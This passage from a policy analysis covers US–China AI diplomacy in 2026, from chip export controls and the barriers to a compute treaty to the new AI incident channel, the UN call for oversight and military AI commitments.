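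Export controls have not prevented every agreement. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two still reached an understanding on military AI. But the controls would be a bigger obstacle to a compute treaty. China would have to declare its chips, including several hundred thousand smuggled ones, and American officials could use the serial numbers to trace and close the smuggling routes. Inspectors in Chinese chip factories would also learn which foreign machines and materials the factories depend on. A treaty would therefore need an amnesty for chips already in China and a credible rule against using inspection records to enforce export controls, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to accept either.

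### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met only once to discuss AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks lapsed when Trump took office. Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived them, and China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. The two governments could discuss such a protocol without discussing limits on themselves.

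AI was a minor subject in Beijing. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) lists the main results from the two governments' summaries, and AI is not among them. Harding, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, concludes that "grand bargains" are unlikely.

The first dialogue took place in the United States in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That setting suited Bessent, who leads the trade talks, but trade officials are an odd choice for discussing weapons. He proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

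The United States and China accepted the idea within days. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that by the end of Xi's state visit, they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the only matter close to a definition that they are known to have settled.

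On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is known to have published results from the November round.

American officials were fairly open about what they would not negotiate. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The American trade representative said in May that chip export controls were "not a major topic". Trump said first that they had not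 come up, then that they had. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports.

China's public position is less clear. Hours after Trump claimed that Beijing also wanted to leave AI alone, Xi, standing beside him, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He did not propose a limit on training or chips. The Fudan researchers write that China is willing to discuss AI safety and stable supplies, but will not accept conditional American licences as a substitute for fair market access. They expect technical talks on single issues and think the conditions for comprehensive cooperation are still limited.

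China is also building support elsewhere. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer countries would probably raise the same objection to a treaty that froze each country's current share of compute.

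On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Xi's statements about cooperation are compatible with this proposal, but he has not said he would let independent overseers into Chinese laboratories. Trump had rejected the general idea four days earlier, so any framework agreed within a year will probably either lack American support or require very little of countries.

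### Did promises on military use advance because they cost less?

By December 2026 the United States and China had a written promise on nuclear weapons and an unwritten understanding on major military operations, but no limit on compute. This is largely because the military commitments required smaller concessions than a compute limit would. A promise that a human will decide on a nuclear launch is no greater a concession for a government with 10 million chips than for one with 1 million. Neither has to accept a compute ratio, admit foreign inspectors or forecast the other's chip production.

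The United States and China do not always accept commitments that require little of them. Both refused to sign the non-binding principles on military AI in A Coruña. The two promises that succeeded were short and bilateral, and the leaders could announce them after a summit without letting other countries shape the wording.

The incident channel also suggests that whether an agreement governs developers or armed forces matters less than how much each side has to give up. The channel concerns dangerous models rather than weapons, yet the two governments agreed on it within a week of the American proposal. Neither gives up much, since each decides for itself what to report. With so few agreements to compare, though, it is hard to tell whether they agreed for that reason or because both presidents wanted something to announce.

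Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. A natural early step on compute would be advance notice of large training runs, which could be sent through the incident channel. The two governments would need to choose the threshold carefully, because a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
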